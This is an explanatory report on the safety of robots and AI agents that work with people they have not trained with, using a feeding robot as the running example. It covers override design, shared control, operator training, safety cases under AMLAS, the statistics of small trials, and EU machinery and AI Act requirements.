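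Newer controls can detect an attempted movement even when the hand does not move. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-day test of one in the home of a 39-year-old man with no movement or feeling below a spinal cord injury in his neck. Fabric sleeves, each with 128 electrodes, picked up faint muscle signals in his forearms when he tried to turn or bend his wrists. He used these signals to drive a mobile robot and move its arm, for example to bring him a drink or scratch his shoulder.

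The system classifies his signals every 40 milliseconds and acts only if at least 6 of the last 11 classifications agree. Along with other smoothing, this cut false commands from 4.2 to 0.1 per cent for the left arm and from 8.3 to 0.5 per cent for the right. But it adds a delay of 240 to 440 milliseconds. A stop presumably takes about as long to register, because earlier classifications have to drop out of the last 11. In the spoon example, this delay would add between 2.4 and 4.4 centimetres to the stopping distance.

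The signals also changed over time. The researchers typically retrained the system twice a day, often because a sleeve had shifted. On one day the man had not slept and seemed to miss several prompts. An emergency stop that relied on the same signals would have the same weaknesses. The robot slowed its wheels automatically near obstacles but had no such protection for its arm and wrist. The man watched those through cameras, and a researcher stayed nearby, ready to stop the robot.

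Caregivers can provide a backup. In the older home trial in *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018), researchers trained a second member of the household to use the robot's emergency stops and drive it with a joystick. Two researchers also lived in the home and observed every use. A caregiver who has to watch this closely might as well do the task themselves, so this backup limits how much independence the robot can offer.

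### Sharing the steering

With shared steering, the robot does much of the work and the person corrects it. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with the intended users that is now mainly of historical interest. The participants were 24 wheelchair users recruited at a trade fair in Germany, 23 of whom had limited or no use of their arms and hands. They guided a robot arm to take an object from a shelf and put it in a basket. Arrows on smart glasses suggested how the arm could move next, and participants chose a movement with their head, a joystick or large buttons.

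All participants completed the task after a short training session, but they often did not know what the arm would do if they followed an arrow. Some wanted a manual option, which the system lacked. When asked how much automation they wanted on a scale up to 10, they most often chose 5, and nobody chose the highest levels. The study did not measure how quickly participants could stop the arm.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tested a newer approach in which a person can correct a trained robot policy at any moment. The arm's movement is a weighted average of two commands:

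movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command.

If the person does nothing, α is 1 and the robot has full control. The researchers compared three rules for what happens when the person steers:

- **Takeover** sets α to 0, so the person has full control.
- **Equal blending** sets α to 0.5.
- **Agreement** sets α to 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands. The robot keeps almost full control if they point the same way, and the person gets almost full control if they are opposed.

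Fourteen able-bodied people tried the system in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real robot arm for tasks such as stacking cups. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Who controls the arm | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

With shared steering, people were active less than half the time on average. A user with quadriplegia also tried the system at home, succeeding at least as often as with manual control and finishing faster, but this result comes from only one person, who was experienced.

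Equal blending gave no advantage in simulation, probably because one task required people to steer against the robot for a long time. If the person's and the robot's commands are equally strong and opposite, they cancel out and the arm stands still. A diner trying to push a spoon away from their face could then stop it but not make it retreat. The takeover rule avoids this by giving the person control whenever their input exceeds a threshold, but the threshold is so low that a tremor could trigger a takeover.

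### Preparing people for the agent's mistakes

People may use an override better if they know what the agent tends to do. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* compared three ways of preparing 60 people, nearly all experienced video-game players, to fly simulated reconnaissance missions with an AI teammate. Twenty read a six-page description of the agent, 20 flew a practice round with it, and 20 learned only how to give it commands. Everyone could let the agent decide, set its priorities, or override it by telling it exactly where to fly.

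The teams earned points for identifying targets and weapons. Identifying a weapon meant flying within its range, and the agent's aircraft could withstand more damage than the person's. Both prepared groups were quicker to give the agent this dangerous work, but average scores were almost the same, at 1,287 after reading, 1,295 after practice and 1,275 with no preparation.

Reading made people more cautious. They overrode the agent more often, used its automatic mode less, and tended to leave all the dangerous work to it. They reliably scored about 1,300 points but missed the bonus for finishing early, because the agent could not identify every weapon alone in the time available. The paper treats this caution as a drawback because it prevented high scores. In a care setting, steady results with few very bad ones might be preferable.

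People who had practised with the agent were more willing to try its automatic mode, but they reported more effort and frustration than the other groups. Neither reading the documentation nor practising clearly improved people's understanding of the agent. On a three-question quiz, the readers averaged 1.85 correct answers, those who had practised 1.84 and the unprepared group 1.50, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers recommend combining documentation with both guided and free practice.

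#### Training crews to handle failures

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, used the drone simulator from the Synthetic Teammate project to test two kinds of training. Each of the 30 three-person teams had two participants and a researcher who secretly played an artificial pilot. Ten teams received each of the following:

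- **Coordination training.** During a 40-minute practice mission, the pilot asked for missing information after 20 seconds instead of 60 and shared its own information sooner.
- **Trust training.** The researchers told the crew that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. The pilot then responded late in practice, and a researcher prompted the crew to send the message again.
- **Standard training**, which covered the basic tasks.

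The teams then flew five missions, with two failures in each of the last four. As in the earlier drone experiment, the failures affected the equipment or the pilot's behaviour. When the pilot misinterpreted a message, the crew could not override it, because only the pilot could steer. They had to keep sending the right information until the pilot interpreted it correctly.

Teams with coordination training overcame more of the pilot's failures than teams with standard training (p = .024). They also photographed targets more efficiently and volunteered more information. These habits lasted after the pilot returned to its usual behaviour, which is some evidence that teams keep good habits once the prompting stops. But the training did not help with equipment failures, which often required teams to find a new way to pass information.

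After the last mission, crews given trust training agreed more strongly that they trusted the pilot than the other crews did, although a longer questionnaire found no significant difference. They were no better at overcoming the pilot's failures. Warning people that an agent makes mistakes may prevent disappointment without teaching them how to handle them.

The researchers had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and trust training to help with the pilot's failures. Neither prediction held, and each group had only ten teams, so the benefit of coordination training needs confirmation in another experiment.

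### Stepping in too late or too early

People who rely too much on an agent may not step in when it fails. The drone crews described earlier overcame fewer of the pilot's failures as they gained experience with it. In *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024), human operators monitored conversations between people and an automated listener and could take over whenever they thought a conversation was breaking down. In preliminary tests, nearly half of the operators never took over, even during long silences.

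The researchers suspected that the operators were unfamiliar with the system or felt it was rude to interrupt, so too much trust may not explain their hesitation. The researchers added a message telling operators when to take over. A caregiver might similarly hesitate to interrupt a robot in the middle of a meal.

Other people step in too soon. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. They could intervene once per mission, and the robot got stuck during each one. Novices intervened significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot time to solve the problem itself. The analysis seems to have treated each person's four missions as independent, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks. Stopping a robot early may also be sensible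 when it is close to someone's face.

A needless takeover can turn success into failure. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* reports that seven participants gave the agent so many detailed instructions that they neglected their own aircraft, and some failed the round. *Body and Soul* (2026) found a similar problem when an AI, rather than a person, supervised a robot. The robot completed 11 tasks alone but failed them under supervision, and the supervisor had intervened in every one. In three, it tried to correct the robot's grip, missed, and then kept the gripper closed, which made a second attempt impossible. Supervision still helped more often than it hurt, turning at least 35 of the robot's 85 failures into successes.

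People's sense that they should have stepped in is weak evidence that stepping in would have helped. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), operators who watched search-and-rescue robots work alone described moments when they would have acted differently. One thought this would have earned two more points, but the operators had no chance to test their judgments.

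#### Who is in control?

Shared control can also leave people unsure which commands the robot is following. The wheelchair users in the 2024 study had this difficulty with the arrows. The SAPS system might also confuse people, because its policy regains control of the real arm's gripper five seconds after a person opens or closes it. Someone who had opened the gripper to free a sleeve might not expect it to close again.

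The robot in the study by Yang and colleagues had a clearer rule for driving between rooms. It followed its planned route only while the man signalled "forward". If he signalled "back", it reversed, and if he turned against the planned direction, his command replaced the robot's. He could therefore stop the robot by relaxing, without working out what it was planning.

### What happens when a handover fails?

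A robot that asks a person to take over needs a plan in case nobody does. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) organises 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research into 21 groups. Under the group that covers failed handovers, the robot must stay in a safe state and alert the operator to its reduced performance and to the transfer of control.

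The taxonomy also divides the work after a failure between the robot and the person. The robot detects the problem and makes itself safe, the person usually decides what to do next, and both carry out the decision. The robot has to report the type of failure and how serious it is, because a general error message gives the person too little to act on.

Suppose a feeding robot loses track of the diner's face and asks the diner to steer. If the diner doesn't answer, the robot should move to a safe position, explain the problem and call a caregiver, rather than treat the silence as permission to continue. For a lifting robot, a safe state has to include supporting the person.

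Some of the requirements come from factories and do not suit care. One allows a robot to resume work after a failure only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace. This protects a factory worker who is still within the robot's reach. But a diner is always within reach of a feeding robot, so under this rule they would need another person to restart it after every failure.

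Mavridou and colleagues applied their taxonomy to another 448 requirements. Only four concerned overriding or shutting down the robot, three concerned restarting it and one concerned recovery from failure. Of the 76 healthcare requirements, one concerned override or shutdown and none covered a failed handover. The researchers chose the sources of these requirements to represent a range of uses, and other standards may fill some of the gaps.

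## What would a safety case for unseen partners have to show?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. For unseen partners, it would have to show that an agent stays acceptably safe with people it has never practised with, including people who move or respond in ways its developers did not expect.

The argument in a safety case explains why the evidence supports the claims. For example, one claim might be that a feeding robot stops when the diner turns away, and the evidence might be 500 recorded trials in which it did. The argument might be that these trials support the claim because the diners resembled the intended users and the robot had the same sensors as the model on sale. Without the argument, a reader cannot tell whether the trials involved 500 people or one engineer repeating the test.

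### Building the argument with AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine-learning components. Developers work through six stages:

1. Describe the system and its surroundings, and work out how an error by the learned component could contribute to an injury.
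2. Turn the resulting safety requirements into something measurable. "Identify pedestrians", for example, might become a limit on how far the box that the model draws may extend beyond the person.
3. Specify what the data must cover, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Train the model and record the design decisions.
5. Have an independent team verify the model with data the developers have never seen.
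6. Install the model in the complete system, test it there, and monitor whether the earlier assumptions still hold.

Each stage adds a part to the written argument, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one fails. The whole process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a complete safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency brake.

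AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, but a robot that learns by trial and error generates its own data as it practises. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) therefore replace AMLAS's three data sets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. In their worked example, a simulated delivery vehicle has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and several zones that could damage its cargo. The vehicle met all the requirements in the developers' 1,000 tests. The verification team then ran 500 tests from random positions and 250 that started close to the obstacle.

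| Measure | Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in risky zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle missed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the planning stage. The passing results are also weaker evidence than they appear. The success rate of 60.8 per cent comes from 500 trials and has a margin of error of about four points, so the true rate could be below 60 per cent. The second requirement applies to every journey, but the results give only an average. Many journeys could exceed 20 steps even if the average is 15.5. Developers of a feeding robot would make the same mistake if they averaged its results across diners.

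The vehicle had no human partner. When a robot trains with simulated people, they are part of its training environment, so the AMLAS requirement for complete data applies to them too. A simulator with excellent physics would not meet that requirement if all its simulated people ate in the same way.

### A worked case for a feeding robot

Suppose a company wants to sell a feeding robot in which a learned model decides when to bring the spoon forward. The intended users are adults who cannot feed themselves but can chew and swallow soft food and turn their heads away. They eat at home with a caregiver within earshot. The top claim of the safety case is that the robot is acceptably safe for these people in this setting.

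"Acceptably" needs a definition before testing starts. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving one from an existing system, published standards, or the views of users and experts. For a feeding robot, the obvious comparison is being fed by a caregiver. For illustration, suppose everyone involved agrees that no more than 1 user in 100 should have an injury that needs treatment during the first month. The top claim then depends on seven others.

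| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has defined the intended users. | A written profile of how they move, communicate and swallow, which a therapist can check before the first meal | People outside the profile receive the robot anyway, or two therapists disagree about who fits it |
| The robot performs well with people kept out of training. | Separate results for each person in a group recruited by an independent team | The developers adjusted the robot to suit these people, or a good average hides someone it failed |
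| The developer has searched for the worst plausible behaviour. | A search for natural movements that cause failures, such as RIGID, based on recordings of intended users | A user or tester makes an ordinary movement that causes a worse failure than the search found |
| The robot detects unfamiliar users. | Rates of missed warnings and false alarms with people unlike the training partners | The monitor raises no alarm while the robot and the diner misunderstand each other |
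| The fallback is safe. | Tests of every fallback at each stage of a bite, including with the spoon in the mouth, and a record of how often the robot uses them | Withdrawing the spoon injures someone, or the robot stops so often that the person goes hungry |
| The override is usable. | Timed tests in which intended users stop the robot with their own controls, including when tired | The spoon can arrive before the user's command takes effect, and nothing else stops it |
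| The company monitors use after release. | Logs, reports from users and caregivers, and a named person with the authority to withdraw the robot | Near misses go unreported, or an update changes the policy without new tests |

The user profile affects every other claim. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men made up 93.6 per cent of its training data, although hospitals would use it for women too. A feeding robot for "adults with limited arm movement" could similarly have too little training data from people with tremors. The company could exclude them from the profile, which would make the safety case easier to support but the robot less useful. Users can also stop fitting the profile after buying the robot, for example if a progressive illness weakens their swallowing, so a single check at the start is not enough.

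For the second claim, the AMLAS rule that verification data be hidden from developers has to apply to people too. Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers who can see the verification data tend to fix those cases instead of making the model work more generally. Meals eaten by people who helped to design the robot therefore count as development data. A separate team should recruit the test users, preferably through different clinics.

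An independent team should also search for difficult behaviour, since random tests may rarely include it. Finding no dangerous movement is more reassuring when the search was more thorough, so the safety case should state how long the search ran, which movements it could produce and whose recordings were used to define natural movement.

#### Safeguards can fail together

Detection, fallback and override form a chain. Suppose the monitor misses 10 per cent of dangerous misunderstandings and the fallback fails in 5 per cent of those it catches. The share that gets past both is

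0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5 per cent.

If users can stop the robot in half of the remaining cases, the figure falls to about 7 per cent. But this assumes that the user's chance of stopping the robot does not depend on why the other safeguards failed. A coughing fit could confuse the sensors and also keep the diner from pressing the button. Testing each safeguard on its own would miss this, so the evidence should include trials in which one event affects several safeguards at once.

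Hawkins and colleagues say developers should account for how people affect safety, including through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. If a developer counts a caregiver as a safeguard, it also has to show that the caregiver will still be paying attention in the third month of use.

#### Monitoring after release

Some assumptions will prove wrong only once the system is in use. AMLAS requires developers to monitor the important ones and plan what happens when they fail. In one of its examples, a self-driving car hands control back to the driver when the daylight it relies on fades. A feeding robot could similarly check the diner's posture and the lighting before each meal.

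Hawkins and colleagues also ask for a log of the model's errors. Imrie and colleagues add that with reinforcement learning the log should cover sequences of events, because each action may look harmless on its own. A robot that approaches, stops and approaches again may do nothing wrong at any one moment, yet never deliver the food. The diner's condition also matters. The taxonomy by Mavridou and colleagues includes systems that detect an operator's fatigue and adjust to it.

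### How little a small trial can prove

Suppose a company tests the robot with *n* people chosen at random from the intended users, and none of them experiences a failure. Let *p* be the share of all intended users who would experience one in the same kind of trial. The chance that the trial includes none of these people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

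*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Users tested, none with a failure | 95% upper bound on the share who would experience one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For larger trials, the bound is roughly 3 divided by *n*. A perfect result with two users, the number in the WAFFLE and FEAST home trials, could come from a robot that fails most people. Even after a perfect result with 15 users, the robot could still fail more than one person in six. If it would fail 10 per cent of users, a trial of 15 would have about a 21 per cent chance of showing no failures (0.9¹⁵).

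The illustrative target of 1 in 100 would require 299 users without a single injury. If one person were injured, the company would need about 473 users in total to support the same claim. A target of 1 in 1,000 would require nearly 3,000 users with no injuries.

#### Why more bites do not mean more users

The two home users in the WAFFLE trial ate 24 bites between them. Treating these as 24 independent tests would give an upper bound of about 12 per cent on the failure rate per bite. The upper bound on the share of users who would experience a failure is still 78 per cent.

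Many failures depend on something that stays the same from bite to bite, such as a person's tremor or the way they open their mouth. If the robot copes with these features once, it will probably cope again, so the 50th bite adds little information about other people. Statisticians express this with an effective sample size. If *k* people each eat *m* bites, it is

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 (no more alike than results from different people) to 1 (identical). Twenty people eating 50 bites each produce 1,000 bites. If ρ is 0, these count as 1,000 separate observations. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 39, and if ρ is 1, as 20.

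Repeated meals are still worth recording because they can reveal problems that develop as someone tires or the light changes. They also matter because the bound covers only the length of the trial. If 299 people each eat 12 bites without injury, the company has evidence about only the first 12 bites, but its target covers the first month.

#### Who the numbers describe

The calculation also assumes that test participants are randomly selected from the people who will use the robot, so healthy students cannot stand in for them, however many are tested. Testing with 625 simulated strangers, as in Assistax, could bring the bound below half a per cent, but only for the simulated population.

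A good overall result can hide a problem with a smaller group. If one intended user in ten has a strong tremor, a random sample of 299 would include about 30 of them. Even with no failures, the upper bound on their failure rate would be about 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the whole sample. The company could recruit more people with tremors, or it could state in the safety case that the evidence for them is weaker.

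Few companies could recruit 299 people who need help with eating and observe each of them for a month, so trials alone are unlikely to support a strong claim about rare injuries. Some other evidence depends less on who is eating. For example, a bench test of a spoon holder that snaps under a certain force applies to every diner.

### Assure the cooperation or limit the harm?

Because of this difficulty, people disagree about what the safety case should rest on. One position is that developers must show that the robot has learned to understand and respond to unfamiliar people well enough. The other is that nobody can show this convincingly, so the robot should have fixed limits on force and speed that make failures of cooperation nearly harmless.

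Zhong and colleagues take the second position about robots in general, basing every safety guarantee on their fixed safety check and fallbacks rather than on the learned model. This makes the safety case much smaller, because the company can test the limits on a bench and doesn't have to predict how every diner will behave. AMLAS also lets developers set less demanding requirements for a learned component when a conventional one provides backup.

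Zhong and colleagues say that the guarantee does not establish whether the robot will succeed at its task, and it covers only hazards that the robot's model includes. It also assumes that the robot's map of free space is reliable, and it excludes sensor blind spots and obstacles that are not rigid. Feeding a person involves both, because the diner's lips and cheeks are not rigid and the spoon blocks part of the camera's view as it reaches them.

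The main objection is that some injuries involve no excessive force. A feeding robot that keeps stopping may leave a person unfed, and a lifting robot that moves slowly and gently can still let someone fall. A feeding robot can also cause choking by gently delivering food as the diner breathes in to speak. In these cases, the failure of cooperation causes the harm. Hawkins and colleagues give a related warning that a system can be safe but unfit for its purpose.

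Supporters of fixed limits can reply that safeguards can cover more than force and speed. Hunger develops slowly, so a timer could call a caregiver if the robot has delivered no food for ten minutes. A harness could hold someone who loses their balance. These measures don't depend on the robot understanding its partner, and developers can test them separately.

The reply works well for a missed meal if a caregiver is available. It works less well for choking, because the robot must recognise a bad moment before it delivers the food, and that is the kind of judgment the learned model makes. For lifting, a harness could prevent a fall, but somebody has to fit it, and it must suit the person's body. A robot that relies on its own arms must judge how much support an unfamiliar person needs.

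A feeding robot's safety case could therefore rely on fixed limits to guard against spoon injuries and on a caregiver to deal with missed meals. It would still need evidence of good cooperation to show that the robot offers food at safe moments and is useful enough to justify its remaining risks. A lifting robot would need much stronger evidence of cooperation, because a misunderstanding can cause a serious injury within a second or two.

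### What standards and law require

In Europe, the rules for a feeding robot depend partly on whether the manufacturer sells it as a machine or as a medical device. Several of the main requirements have not yet taken effect.

#### ISO 13482

The published edition of ISO 13482, the international safety standard for service robots, dates from 2014. According to BSI, the British standards body, people had little experience of such robots in real use then. In mid-2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* listed a second edition as a final draft, still awaiting final approval.

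ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the earlier consultation draft of the new edition, lets manufacturers depart from its specific measures if a risk assessment shows what other protection the robot needs. For that assessment, it relies on ISO 12100, a general machinery standard that covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. The draft has separate clauses on autonomous decisions, physical contact, stopping, and manual and autonomous modes. For wearable robots, it also lists "unharmonized and uncoordinated motion" as a hazard, which comes close to describing a coordination breakdown.

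Some of the supporting standards contain measurements of the human body and of how fast people move. A footnote in the draft tells manufacturers to consider whether these figures suit the robot's intended users, especially older people and children. The draft does not apply to medical devices, so it would not cover a feeding robot sold as one.

#### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces an older directive. AREA (2026), a trade association for refrigeration contractors, still listed that date in July 2026. Under the regulation's ergonomics requirements, reproduced by Certifico, manufacturers must allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina, adapt the controls to operators' "foreseeable characteristics", and avoid monitoring that requires long concentration. A feeding robot that is safe only if the diner watches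 the spoon for an hour would be hard to reconcile with the requirement on monitoring.

The regulation requires a control that can bring a machine safely to a complete stop, and most machines also need an emergency stop. According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning and whose behaviour can evolve. This could apply to a learned monitor that controls when the spoon stops. It would not apply to a fixed force limit, which gives manufacturers another reason to prefer one.

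#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*. This is meant to reduce risks in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes uses outside the intended purpose that result from predictable human behaviour. The people overseeing the system must be able to override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The passage quoted in SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Implementation Guide* specifies that the system should then halt "in a safe state".

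The Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted in 2026, postpones these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as education and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. It also removes machinery from the AI Act's full high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary that includes the amended wording, explains that the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

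A high-risk feeding robot sold as a machine would therefore come under the Machinery Regulation in January 2027 and under its version of the oversight rules by August 2028. If the manufacturer sold it as a medical device and its AI counted as high-risk, Article 14 of the AI Act would apply directly from August 2028. The Act exempts further units of a model already on the market before the deadline, as long as the design does not change significantly. Whether the manufacturer has to comply could depend on whether retraining the robot's policy counts as a significant change.

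The law's idea of misuse fits some unfamiliar users poorly, because a diner with a tremor is not misusing the robot by shaking. If the user profile includes people with tremors, their movements are part of the intended use, and the manufacturer has to design for them. The manufacturer still has to consider these users if the profile excludes them, since families may buy the robot for them anyway. Neither Article 14 nor the ergonomics clause specifies how many unfamiliar people to test with, so a manufacturer would have to justify the number it chose.

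### When the harm is a badly prepared trainee

The main hazard of an artificial teammate in a training simulator appears after the exercise, when the trainee works with human colleagues. The top claim would be that people who practise with the agent are at least as well prepared for an unfamiliar human team as people who practise in the usual way.

The same seven claims apply to a training simulator, but they need different evidence. The profile has to describe both the trainees and the teams they will join. Developers would search for exercises in which the agent rewards a bad habit, such as waiting for a request before sharing a warning. A safe fallback would make clear to trainees that the agent has failed. An instructor would control the override, and monitoring would have to continue in the trainees' later jobs.

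Counting the trainees who never failed would prove little, because people trained entirely by humans also make mistakes. The developer would need a comparison group of human-trained people and a margin set in advance. The calculation must also account for the influence crew members have on one another, because 30 people in ten crews of three may provide little more information than ten independent observations.

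The disagreement over assuring cooperation also arises for training simulators. A training organisation could limit how much each trainee practises with the agent and require a final assessment with an unfamiliar human crew, instead of proving that the agent teaches good teamwork. The assessment would catch some bad habits before they could do harm, but only if it tested for them directly, for example by seeing whether the trainee gives a warning without being asked.
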